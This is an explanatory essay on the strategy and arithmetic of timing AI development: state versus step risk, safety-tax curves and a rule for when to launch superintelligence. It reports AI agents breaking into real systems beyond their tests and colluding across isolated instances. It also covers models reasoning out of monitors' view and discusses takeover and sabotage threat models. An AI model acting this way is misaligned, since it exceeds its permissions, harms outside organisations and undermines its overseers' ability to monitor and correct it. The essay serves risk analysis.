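# Delaying, routing around or accelerating through dangerous stages of AI development

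## What are the choices when a stage of AI development looks dangerous?

As artificial intelligence becomes more capable, it may pass through stages that carry a greater risk of catastrophe than those before them. For example, an AI system that can find flaws in other people's software is more dangerous than one that cannot, at least until someone also has a system that repairs the flaws. People who expect a dangerous stage disagree about whether to wait before entering it, reach advanced AI by another route, or get through it quickly. "Catastrophe" usually has a strong meaning in this debate. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses it for human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare.

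The choice became a practical one in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower gains in AI capability, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind backed the call. OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable model for a little over two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

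### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as humans across a wide variety of tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. A misaligned system pursues other goals, and people might be unable to stop one that is superintelligent.

AI-automated research is AI doing the work of AI researchers, such as writing code, running experiments and designing the next model. Each generation of AI can then help to build a better one. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, and Amodei wrote that it was starting to happen across the industry.

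Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far surpassing human experts. *Plan B for Strong AI* (Bess, 2020) uses the common terms "hard" for a swift, disruptive takeoff and "soft" for an incremental one that produces fairly stable machines without runaway cycles of self-improvement. A hard takeoff would leave people little time to notice that a stage was dangerous, let alone choose a strategy for it.

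### Three strategies and their mixtures

Delay means reaching a given capability later than otherwise, by pausing or slowing progress. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed slowing research to put off superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group does not think people can prevent superintelligence permanently, and it wants the world to be ready when it comes.

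Routing around a dangerous stage means avoiding it, either by developing technologies in a different order or by building a different kind of AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the first approach differential technological development. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz 2017) restates the principle that society should hold back technologies that raise the risk of catastrophe and speed up those that lower it. For example, society could support vaccine research while discouraging research that makes pathogens easier to engineer. An old candidate for the second approach is brain emulation, which means copying the workings of a human brain in software. It is attractive because an emulation might inherit human values. *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's guide to part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), also lists the difficulty that people might still build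 ordinary AI afterwards, in which case humanity would face two transitions.

Acceleration means speeding up development to get through a dangerous stage sooner. For example, if AI finds software flaws faster than engineers can fix them, a developer could accelerate by hurrying to build AI that writes reliable fixes.

Many proposals combine these choices. One combination is to go fast and then slow. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) finds that under many assumptions the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. Another is to go slow and then fast. A government might hold capability down while researchers learn to monitor AI agents, then let developers move quickly through the stage in which those agents are most dangerous. A third is to delay while building an alternative. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global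 ban on advanced AI, have suggested that genetically engineered geniuses could eventually help humanity make the transition safely.

AI progress that is fast then slow could produce superintelligence in the same year as progress that is slow then fast. But AI would be more capable during the slow months if the fast period came first, and that can matter a great deal if some levels of capability are more dangerous than others.

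### How risk adds up over time

The hazard is the chance per month or year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Multiplying a constant hazard by the time spent under it gives the cumulative hazard. At 1 percent a month for a year, the cumulative hazard is 0.01 × 12 = 0.12.

This is not quite the probability of a catastrophe. The second month's 1 percent applies only if humanity survived the first month, and the third month's only if it survived the second. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the standard formula for a hazard that acts continuously:

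probability of survival = e^(−H)

Here H is the cumulative hazard and e is about 2.718. With H at 0.12, the probability of survival is 88.7 percent, so the probability of a catastrophe is about 11 percent. Compounding a 1 percent monthly risk over 12 months gives nearly the same answer, since 1 − 0.99^12 is 11.4 percent.

The gap between the cumulative hazard and the probability widens over time. At 1 percent a month, five years gives a cumulative hazard of 0.6 and a probability of 45 percent. Ten years gives a probability of 70 percent and a cumulative hazard of 1.2, which cannot be a probability because it is greater than 1.

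If the hazard changes from month to month, the cumulative hazard is the sum of the monthly figures. Suppose the hazard is 0.1 percent a month for two years, 2 percent a month for the next six months, and 0.1 percent a month for two more years. Each quiet period adds 0.024 and the dangerous stage adds 0.12, so six of the fifty-four months account for about 70 percent of the total. An extra year in a quiet period would add 0.012, while an extra year in the dangerous stage would add 0.24, twenty times as much. It is therefore hard to judge whether a delay is a good idea without knowing when it would happen.

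### State risk and step risk

The arithmetic above assumes that danger builds up with time, which is not true of every danger. In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in a situation, and it grows with the time spent there. Asteroids are the usual example. As EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* points out, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029, unless someone deflects it. A step risk comes from moving to a new situation, however long the move takes. Creating the first superintelligence is a common example, because much of the danger depends on whether that system turns out to be aligned.

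The philosopher Toby Ord took up the distinction in chapter 7 of *The Precipice* (2020), where he calls step risk "transition risk". The distinction also applies outside AI. The essay *a simple model of agi deployment risk* gives the example of a geoengineering project that might permanently reduce the danger from climate change but could itself cause a catastrophe if people botched it.

Considered alone, state risk is a reason to move faster. Suppose a stage has a hazard of 1 percent a month and normally lasts a year. Getting through it in six months cuts the cumulative hazard from 0.12 to 0.06, and the probability of a catastrophe falls from about 11 percent to about 6 percent. Taking two years raises the probability to about 21 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that moving faster through a range of technology levels lowers the cumulative hazard from that range whenever the hazard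 depends only on the level of technology. This is a strong condition. If developers halved the time by skipping tests, and this doubled the monthly hazard, the cumulative hazard would still be 0.12.

Waiting reduces step risk only if the step becomes safer in the meantime. If launching a superintelligence today has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and nobody learns anything useful in the next ten years, launching it then will be just as risky.

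Most real decisions involve some of each. Suppose that the launch risk is 20 percent today, that a year of safety research would cut it to 18 percent, and that all other dangers together have a 0.5 percent chance per year of ending civilisation. Launching now gives an 80 percent chance of survival. Waiting a year gives 0.995 × 0.82, or 81.6 percent, so it is better to wait. But if the research fails and the launch risk stays at 20 percent, the year's wait gives 0.995 × 0.80, or 79.6 percent, which is slightly worse than launching at once. (Never launching avoids the step risk entirely, at the price of living with the state risk permanently.)

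The relative size of the two risks matters, and writers on this subject often use Ord's estimates. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses them to compare AI with other dangers. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at about 1 in 10 this century, compared with about 1 in 1,000 per century for nuclear war and about 1 in 10,000 for all natural risks together. On these numbers, the state risks are small next to the step risk from AI, and even a modest improvement in safety would justify a year's wait. However, Ord's figures are one person's judgements, and other new technologies could add considerably to the danger of waiting.

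The EA Forum entry infers from Ord's estimates that most existential risk comes from transitions. This seems a little hasty, because it assumes that human-made risks are mostly step risks and natural ones are mostly state risks. Nuclear war is a human-made state risk, since its probability builds up year after year.

Another, more exotic objection to the view that state risks are low appears in *Superintelligence 27*, as a disagreement with Bostrom. Astronomers can detect around 10^22 stars and have seen no sign of another civilisation, so something must usually prevent life from spreading through space. If that obstacle lies in humanity's future, it is probably something other than a runaway superintelligence, because a superintelligence that spread through space would be visible too. That would make the dangers that come before AI larger than they look. But the obstacle may just as well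 lie in the past, such as at the origin of life, in which case the silence is no evidence of danger ahead. An AI could also destroy its makers without spreading through space. The argument is a reason to be less sure that waiting adds little risk, but it doesn't provide a usable estimate of how much risk waiting adds.

A stage of AI development can contain both kinds of risk. A company running many misaligned agents faces a state risk, because every further month gives them another opportunity to do damage. Handing control of something important to a new system is closer to a step risk. In an interview with Fitch, Ord compared humanity's present era to a walk along a narrow ledge with a steep drop on one side. The comparison fits a dangerous stage of AI quite well, because a walker who lingers may lose their footing in a gust of wind and one who runs may trip.

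### What the answer depends on

Whether to wait, take another route or hurry through a dangerous stage depends on how the danger changes as AI develops, what people can do with extra time, what would be lost by waiting, and what rivals do.

The shape of the danger is how the hazard changes as AI becomes more capable. Speed makes most sense if the hazard rises and then falls, because there is then a safe stage to reach. If the hazard never falls far enough, catastrophe eventually becomes almost certain. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* gives the cumulative risk over N periods as 1 − (1 − r)^N, where r is a constant risk per period. Even at 1 percent per century, the chance of surviving a thousand centuries is less than 1 in 20,000.

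The choice also depends on whether the danger comes on a fixed date or when a certain technology is developed. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) considers what would happen if all progress came a year early. If an asteroid were going to end humanity on a set date, people would trade a year at today's quality of life for a year at a later, higher one. If a future invention were going to end humanity, it would do so a year earlier, and people would just lose a year.

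The value of extra time depends on how people use it, and a year may be worth more at one stage than at another. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* argues that alignment research becomes more relevant as superintelligence gets closer, because researchers can be more confident that they are studying the techniques that will produce it. Betz reconstructs a related argument from Bostrom's book that society will prepare seriously only once a large research effort is under way, so starting that effort early could leave more time for preparation than delaying it.

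Waiting prolongs exposure to the state risks above, and in the meantime people die of diseases that advanced AI might have cured. How much those deaths count against waiting depends partly on one's moral view. On a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, they are a strong reason for speed. Someone who gives equal weight to future generations will usually accept a longer wait for a safer transition.

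A developer that slows down alone may only let a less careful rival reach the dangerous stage first. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives the prospect of authoritarian states building AI first as one reason to slow down without stopping. Rivals may also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. A government that fears destruction in a nuclear war has more to lose by waiting than humanity as a whole does, so it may rationally launch a superintelligence at a risk too high for everyone else. *a simple model of agi deployment risk* concludes that publishing a safety technique could therefore increase the total danger, if the technique makes a launch safe enough to tempt such a government but still too risky for the rest of the world.

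## Which stage of AI development is the most dangerous?

People who worry about advanced AI mostly agree that the danger will rise as AI becomes more capable, but they disagree about whether it will later fall. Accelerating through a dangerous stage makes sense only if it does. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt has devised a way to graph how danger could change as capability grows, and he thinks the danger will probably peak and then fall.

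### Safety tax functions

*Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) starts with a graph for any dangerous technology. The horizontal axis is capability (C), and the vertical axis is the level of safety needed at that capability to avert the risk (S).

Some problems only have to be solved once. Engineers found fire-resistant materials, for example, and the same materials protect much larger buildings than anyone first had in mind. After such a discovery, the line for S goes flat. Other problems are permanent. In computer security, each advance in the underlying technology opens new ways to attack, so the line for S keeps climbing. Many real problems combine a large part that can be solved once with a smaller part that never goes away.

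Cotton-Barratt next puts both axes in the same unit, measuring each level of capability or safety by the work it would normally take to reach it, in dollars or researcher-months. The safety tax is safety (S) divided by capability (C). At a tax of 10 percent, developers need one month of safety work for every ten months of capability work. If both axes are logarithmic, every constant tax is a 45-degree line, because log S = log C + log(tax). Finally, he plots the tax on the vertical axis to show where the required tax is highest.

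Here is an invented example, in researcher-years, with the tax in brackets:

| Capability work so far | Safety work needed, once-and-done | Safety work needed, permanent | Safety work needed, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 (10%) | 10 (10%) | 10 (10%) |
| 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 100 (10%) | 300 (30%) |
| 10,000 | 300 (3%) | 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| 100,000 | 300 (0.3%) | 10,000 (10%) | 5,000 (5%) |

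In the mixed problem, the tax peaks at 1,000 and then falls towards a permanent level. Safety work's share falls after the peak, but its total amount never does.

Cotton-Barratt expects most dangerous technologies to have a peak of this kind. A technology with no power needs hardly any safety work, and a mature one needs a constant amount, since there is nothing important left to discover about making it better or safer. Somewhere in between, people have to do safety research as well as implement safety measures, so the tax is likely to be higher. He thinks there could also be several peaks, or none if researchers finished the safety research before they finished making the technology efficient.

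He thinks the height of the peak probably matters most, because a developer who needs 0.1 percent as much safety work as capability work has an easy task, and one who needs a thousand times as much does not. He guesses that the peak's suddenness comes next, followed by its duration and then the level of the permanent tax. Suddenness is a problem because capability can jump. Suppose a developer in the mixed column has done 500 researcher-years of capability work and 50 of safety work, and a lucky discovery takes it straight to the capability expected at 1,000. It now needs 250 more researcher-years of safety work before it is safe, and should do almost nothing else until then, which would mean pausing capability research.

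The safety tax is the effort needed to keep risk at an acceptable level, and the hazard depends on whether anyone makes that effort, so a stage with a high tax is not necessarily dangerous. Developers in the mixed column would be in danger only around the peak if they always spent 10 percent, and at no stage if they always spent 30 percent. In practice safety is a matter of degree, so Cotton-Barratt replaces the single line with a set of contours, one for each level of risk that people might tolerate. He thinks the contours for AI may be far apart, because nobody knows how hard the safety problem is.

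### The case for a peak at moderate superintelligence

Cotton-Barratt thinks that the danger from AI probably peaks when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. He is not very confident of this, and he bases it on arguments about how AI will develop rather than on measurements.

He argues that early AGI lacks the power to do the worst things. A system about as clever as a human would find it hard to gain enough money and support to become a major force in the world. It would also struggle to run its own leading AI laboratory, which takes a huge amount of computing power and would be hard to hide. It might secretly steer the work of an existing laboratory, but the staff control the hardware and can look for signs of this. Something could still go badly wrong, but it would be more likely to stop short of an existential catastrophe.

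Strong superintelligence would be far more powerful, but he expects people to know much more about alignment by then. The first safe minds may need constant supervision, but later research could find designs that mostly think safely by construction and need little checking. Moderately superintelligent systems would have worked out much of the theory, and people would have had a lot of practice. People would also know more about which technical paths were dangerous, so they could more easily agree to accept a high tax.

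Between today's AI and strong superintelligence, AI may automate some fields of research long before others. Moderate superintelligence, for example, might automate capability research long before safety research. Today all fields still move at roughly human speed, so none can get too far ahead. Strong superintelligence could probably automate every field, and the balance between them would depend on how people divided computing power.

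The reverse could also happen, as he admits, but there are reasons to expect capability research to go first. An AI can try thousands of changes to a model and keep those that raise its test results, whereas no simple test shows that a model is safe. Good safety research may also need philosophical judgement about which directions are promising. He expects AI to have that judgement by the time it approaches strong superintelligence. That expectation seems less certain than the rest of the argument, since training works best on questions whose answers people can check, and philosophy has few of those.

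METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the researchers estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Humans still controlled the work, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous AI contributions would soon play a larger role.

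The estimate is based on benchmark scores, which measure capability, so it doesn't show whether safety research has sped up as much. Outsiders also can't check it very well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

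### The view that there is no far side

The stage that Cotton-Barratt considers safer depends on moderately superintelligent systems doing good alignment research. If those systems are misaligned, they may do this research badly or sabotage it, and the stronger systems that follow will then be more dangerous instead of less.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, divides the future into a time before AI could kill everyone and a time after. Adler quotes the central passage in a review of the book. In their view, an AI in the earlier period is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, while a superintelligence in the later period would succeed if it tried to kill everyone. Engineers can test their ideas only in the earlier period, but the ideas have to work on the first try in the later one.

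Why might an idea that worked before fail afterwards? The essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* restates the argument in order to criticise it. Developers train an AI on tasks that they can easily grade, in settings where it cannot cause a disaster. The AI later becomes much more intelligent and has many more options than it had in training. Its good behaviour in the first situation may tell people little about what it will do in the second. (The essay's own view is that this case is much weaker than Yudkowsky and Soares claim.)

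Moving faster does not solve this problem. In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that nobody knows how to grow an AI that reliably cares about what its designers want, and that growing more AIs sooner does not teach anyone how. They also doubt that the middle stage would last long. The change from ape-level to human-level intelligence was gradual, but still much too quick for other animals to adapt. Similarly, an AI that needed a large fraction of the world's computing power might discover better algorithms and chips, and soon afterwards there could be a thousand AIs that think far faster than people. In *The Problem*, MIRI, the research institute that Soares leads, also expects superintelligence to follow human-level AI quickly.

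Even on this view, a safe stage could follow the dangerous one, because an aligned superintelligence would be safe. But people cannot reach that stage just by continuing to develop AI. They must solve alignment before they build a superintelligence.

The disagreement with Cotton-Barratt is largely about whether there will be AI that is clever enough to help with alignment and still safe enough to trust. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares assume a sharp threshold, where an AI is either too weak to help much with alignment research or already too dangerous to rely on. If progress is gradual, there may be years of useful systems in between. A commenter on *The Problem* guessed that three years of near-human AGI would make an AI takeover about three times less likely.

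Gradual progress would give people more warnings. A comment on *A non-review* describes an AI that attempts a takeover with only a 10 percent chance of success because it expects stronger AIs to follow. People would probably survive that and learn from it. But the commenter adds that an AI 95 percent sure of succeeding would still be in a situation no earlier system had faced. Gradual progress therefore narrows the gap between that AI and earlier systems, but it doesn't show that the last step is safe. Lawfare treats what will happen before the first superhuman AI as one of three questions the book cannot settle.

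### Danger at present capabilities

Some of the danger is already here. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained access to other organisations' real systems during tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. The company judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. According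 to a list of criticisms in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company had earlier sent Congress a letter calling the configuration error the best explanation, which it later walked back.

One of the four cases happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Its first search covered about 141,000 test transcripts and missed a set that included this case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The late discovery slightly weakens the argument that early AGI is fairly safe because laboratories will be watching for trouble. But none of the incidents came anywhere near a catastrophe, which is consistent with the other part of that argument, that today's systems lack the power to do the worst things.

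Misuse is a separate danger, and people can take it seriously without believing that AI will ever have goals of its own. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face case acted of their own volition, but it says governments and criminals could do terrible damage with such tools. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei writes that Anthropic has seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons.

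Even perfect alignment would not remove the danger of misuse, because an AI that does exactly what its user wants is very dangerous if the user wants to kill people. The danger falls only if safeguards and defences catch up, perhaps with the help of AI. Otherwise it could stay high indefinitely.

Estimates of how soon the most dangerous stage will arrive vary. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. Mother Jones calls such a short timescale an outlier even among people who fear extreme risks from AI, most of whom expect those risks to be a few years away.

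*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) gave METR's best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low as of July. The reviewers thought the risk was low mainly because Anthropic's models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

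METR had reasoned in much the same way about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) agreed that there was very little risk of that model causing a catastrophe by automating research, but it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and relied on other signs that the model was not capable enough. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the catastrophic risk to be low, this time for the July models, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

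If limited capability keeps the risk low, the risk will rise as capability grows unless safeguards improve too. It may not rise smoothly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

### What each shape favours

The danger from AI seems to be rising now. This rise would look much the same whether the danger later falls, levels off or ends in catastrophe, so people can't tell from present evidence which will happen.

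The case for speed is strongest if the hazard has a narrow peak. If the hazard is 3 percent a month over a range of capability that takes six months to cross, the probability of a catastrophe is about 16 percent. Halving either the crossing time or the monthly hazard lowers it to about 9 percent. A narrow peak is therefore also a reason to wait just before it, if people can use the time to prepare. Slowing down inside the peak would be a serious mistake unless it made that stage much safer. If the crossing took eighteen months at the same hazard, the probability would be about 42 percent. Some models assume a very narrow peak, including Gan's, in which three quarters of the hazard falls in the last months of takeoff.

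Accelerating helps much less if the danger rises and then plateaus, because a developer who hurries only starts the long exposure sooner. People would have to reduce the danger, keep AI below the capability level that creates it, or find a kind of AI that avoids it. The danger from misuse could follow this pattern if attackers have a lasting advantage over defenders.

On Yudkowsky and Soares's view, nearly all of the risk is step risk, so delay helps only if researchers use it to find better alignment methods. If they find none, the only safe choice is not to take the step.

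Mistaking one shape for another could be very harmful. People who take a cliff for a narrow peak will hurry over the edge. If they instead take a narrow peak for a cliff, they may stop too late and spend years at the most dangerous level of capability when a safer one was only a few months ahead.

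## When does waiting lower the total risk?

Waiting to launch a superintelligence lowers the total risk as long as safety research removes more danger than nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other threats add in the meantime.

### The timing rule

Let P be the probability that launching now would cause a catastrophe, r the yearly rate at which safety research reduces P, and m the yearly background hazard from everything else. For simplicity, assume that r and m stay constant, that a successful launch permanently ends the background hazard, and that the only goal is humanity's survival.

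Humanity lasts until year t with probability e^(−mt), and a launch in that year succeeds with probability 1 − P. The probability of getting through both is

W = e^(−mt) × (1 − P)

Since P shrinks at rate r, the effect of waiting slightly longer is

dW/dt = e^(−mt) × [rP − m(1 − P)]

The first term in the brackets, rP, is the launch risk that research removes. The second, m(1 − P), is the chance that some other catastrophe comes first and spoils a launch that would have gone well. Waiting pays while the first term is larger, which is the same as saying while rP/(1 − P) is greater than m. When the two sides are equal, people should launch. Solving for P gives the stopping risk:

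P* = m/(m + r)

Suppose that P starts at 20 percent, r is 10 percent a year and m is 0.1 percent a year. That value of m is close to the total of Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* for dangers of human origin other than AI. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers and 1 in 50 for others. Together these come to about 8 percent a century, or a little under 0.1 percent a year.

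At first, waiting lowers launch risk by 2 percentage points a year and adds only 0.08 points of other risk, so total risk falls by about 1.9 points a year. Waiting stops lowering total risk once launch risk has fallen to 0.001/0.101, or about 1 percent. Research takes (1/0.1) × ln(0.20/0.0099) years, or about 30 years, to bring launch risk down that far.

Launching immediately would carry a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. Waiting 30 years cuts the total risk to 3.9 percent, with about 3 points coming from the background hazard and 1 point from the launch. Most of the reduction comes in the first ten years, which bring the total down to 8.3 percent. The total stays below 5 percent for any wait between 20 and 40 years, so missing the ideal date by a decade adds little risk.

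### Fast, slow and no safety progress

The stopping risk depends on how m compares with r. This table keeps the starting risk at 20 percent and the background hazard at 0.1 percent a year:

| Yearly rate at which launch risk falls (r) | Stopping risk | Best wait | Total chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 5 years | 0.6% |
| 10% | 1% | 30 years | 3.9% |
| 1% | 9% | 79 years | 16% |
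| 0.4% | 20% | None | 20% |
| 0% | 100% | None | 20% |

(These are continuous rates, so a rate of 100 percent a year cuts the risk by about 63 percent in the first year and never quite to zero.)

People should wait longest when research is neither very productive nor very unproductive. They should wait for a very safe launch if research is very productive, which won't take long, and accept a dangerous one if it is very unproductive. With these numbers, the longest wait is about 80 years, when r is a little over 1 percent, because progress is then just fast enough to be worth waiting for.

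If r is below 0.4 percent a year, waiting raises the total risk from the start. If r is zero, people should launch immediately even if the launch is 99 percent likely to kill everyone. This extreme conclusion follows from the assumption that m never falls. A constant background hazard will eventually destroy humanity, so any chance of ending it is better than none. If the hazard instead halved every 50 years, humanity would have about a 93 percent chance of surviving if it never launched, compared with 80 percent if it launched at once.

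A larger background hazard shortens the wait. At 1 percent a year instead of 0.1 percent, the stopping risk rises to 9 percent and the best wait falls from 30 years to 8. (The waits also become much shorter if m includes each person's own chance of dying, which matters to people who care mainly about those now alive.)

The constant rate is a guess. It means that when r is 10 percent, the launch risk halves about every seven years, so going from 2 percent to 1 percent takes as long as going from 20 percent to 10 percent. If research instead removed one percentage point every year, people should wait the whole 20 years until no launch risk was left. That steady pace seems too optimistic, because people usually solve the easiest problems first, so the last few points are likely to be the hardest to remove.

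The rule also uses only the current rate of progress, so it can go badly wrong if progress is uneven. Suppose that researchers learn nothing useful for ten years and then make a discovery that cuts the launch risk from 20 percent to 5 percent. In the first year r is zero, so the rule favours launching, with an 80 percent chance of survival. Waiting for the discovery would give a 99 percent chance of surviving the ten years and then a 95 percent chance of surviving the launch, or 94 percent overall. The wait would be worthwhile even if the discovery had only a 6 percent chance of happening. People therefore need to forecast the whole course of safety research and not just its present speed.

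No forecast can justify waiting indefinitely. At 0.1 percent a year, the background hazard alone reaches 20 percent after 223 years, which equals the risk of launching today. Waiting longer would be worse, even if the eventual launch were perfectly safe.

### What a year of research might achieve

Nobody has measured r, because that would require knowing how likely a superintelligence is to cause a catastrophe if it is built before some period of research and if it is built after, and nobody has built one. People have to estimate r from how the research is going and what researchers could do with more time.

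In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argues that extra time is much more useful now than it was in 2023. A pause made little sense then, he writes, because nobody could have said what to do with it. The models of the time could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception, so studying them to learn about aligning powerful AI was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models do misbehave in interesting ways, and he thinks there is almost no end to what researchers can learn from them. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists how he would use the time: running laboratories more carefully, aligning models with human values, understanding what happens inside them, and testing them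 for longer.

In *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown rather than one or two. He doesn't believe researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI speeding up their work.

These two views are closer than they look, because greatly reducing a risk is easier than making it very small. Suppose that research halves the launch risk every 18 months, a rate of about 46 percent a year. The first 18 months would cut the risk from 20 percent to 10 percent, which is a large reduction, but cutting it from 20 percent to 1 percent would take six and a half years. Some disagreement remains, because Amodei also says in the second part of the essay that the right choices can make the risks very small, though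 he does not say how long that would take.

A pause may also gain much less time than it lasts. Lifland reports a model in which delaying one pretraining run (the long first stage, when an AI learns from a huge amount of data) by six weeks, while other research continues, puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. The t in the timing rule is the delay to the launch itself, so this six-week pause would add almost nothing to it.

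### Would AI researchers make waiting unnecessary?

A long delay could still be useful even if AI soon does most alignment research, argues Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, in the tenth essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He thinks automated alignment research is very important because human researchers are too few and too slow. But he expects safety progress to take time even when AI systems do the research, so how much time they have will still matter.

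The timing rule supports this. Suppose that AI makes safety research ten times as productive, so that r rises from 10 percent to 100 percent. The best wait falls from 30 years to 5, but each year of waiting is worth far more. Waiting one year now cuts the total chance of catastrophe from 20 percent to about 7.5 percent, compared with about 18 percent at the old rate.

AI researchers are also unlikely to speed up every part of the work equally, because some steps have to happen in order. A team might need to train a model, watch how it behaves over several months, and use the results to decide what to train next. Extra researchers, human or artificial, cannot run the second experiment before they know the result of the first. If a two-year project consists of one year of thinking and one year of waiting for experiments, an AI that thinks ten times as fast will still need 1.1 years, and no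 increase in thinking speed can bring the total below one year.

A delay also has to allow this research to continue. Carlsmith points out that the most extreme form of restraint, a shutdown of nearly all AI development, can prevent the alignment work it was meant to make time for. If researchers cannot experiment on capable models, r may be close to zero, and the delay will mostly add background risk. But the models they need for their experiments can also help people develop more capable AI, so it would be hard to write rules that allow the research while restraining development. Carlsmith supports a lot of effort to restrain AI when safety requires it, but disagrees with people who would give up on technical safety research and work almost entirely on restraint.

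### Why extra time may achieve little

The systems that matter most do not exist yet. Researchers can study today's models for years and still miss a problem that appears only in a much more capable one. In that case, r would be high at first, while they fix the problems they can see, and then fall towards zero until they get a better model to study. Amodei's comparison with bacteria may then apply again, with today's models as the bacteria. Delay would still be useful, but a very long delay at one level of capability would help less and less as it went on.

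Safety research can also make AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is a common example. Alignment researchers helped develop it, and it helped companies turn language models into popular chatbots. If rivals or commercial pressure determine when superintelligence is launched, such research shortens the time left for safety work. If a year of research brings superintelligence three months closer, the net gain is only nine months.

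Progress in capability can also have the opposite effect and raise r. Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes changes that engineers made to the structure of image-recognition networks to help the networks learn better. The changes unintentionally made the networks much easier to understand too. It isn't obvious which effect on r is larger overall.

As models become more capable, old safety methods can also become less useful. The easiest way to monitor a model is often to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it answers. According to Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey, who works on interpretability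 at Anthropic, worries that more of the models' thinking will happen where people can't read it.

The r in the timing rule is the net rate of progress, after subtracting the new problems that more capable models create. If safety research solves ten problems in a year while more capable models create eight, the launch risk falls much less than it would from the research alone, and it could even rise. Holding capability constant for a while would stop new problems from arriving and could raise r considerably, even if researchers worked no faster.

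### Evidence from interpretability

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, is a useful example because researchers have often written down what they hoped to achieve and how it went.

Progress in mechanistic interpretability has been very uneven. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that researchers first looked for single neurons that each stood for one concept, such as cats, and did not find them. In 2023 they found that combinations of neurons worked better, and they used smaller AIs to map these combinations. By 2024 and 2025, different teams had mapped the same model and got different results, and attempts to use the maps for practical jobs such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods. The field has since started to seem exciting again.

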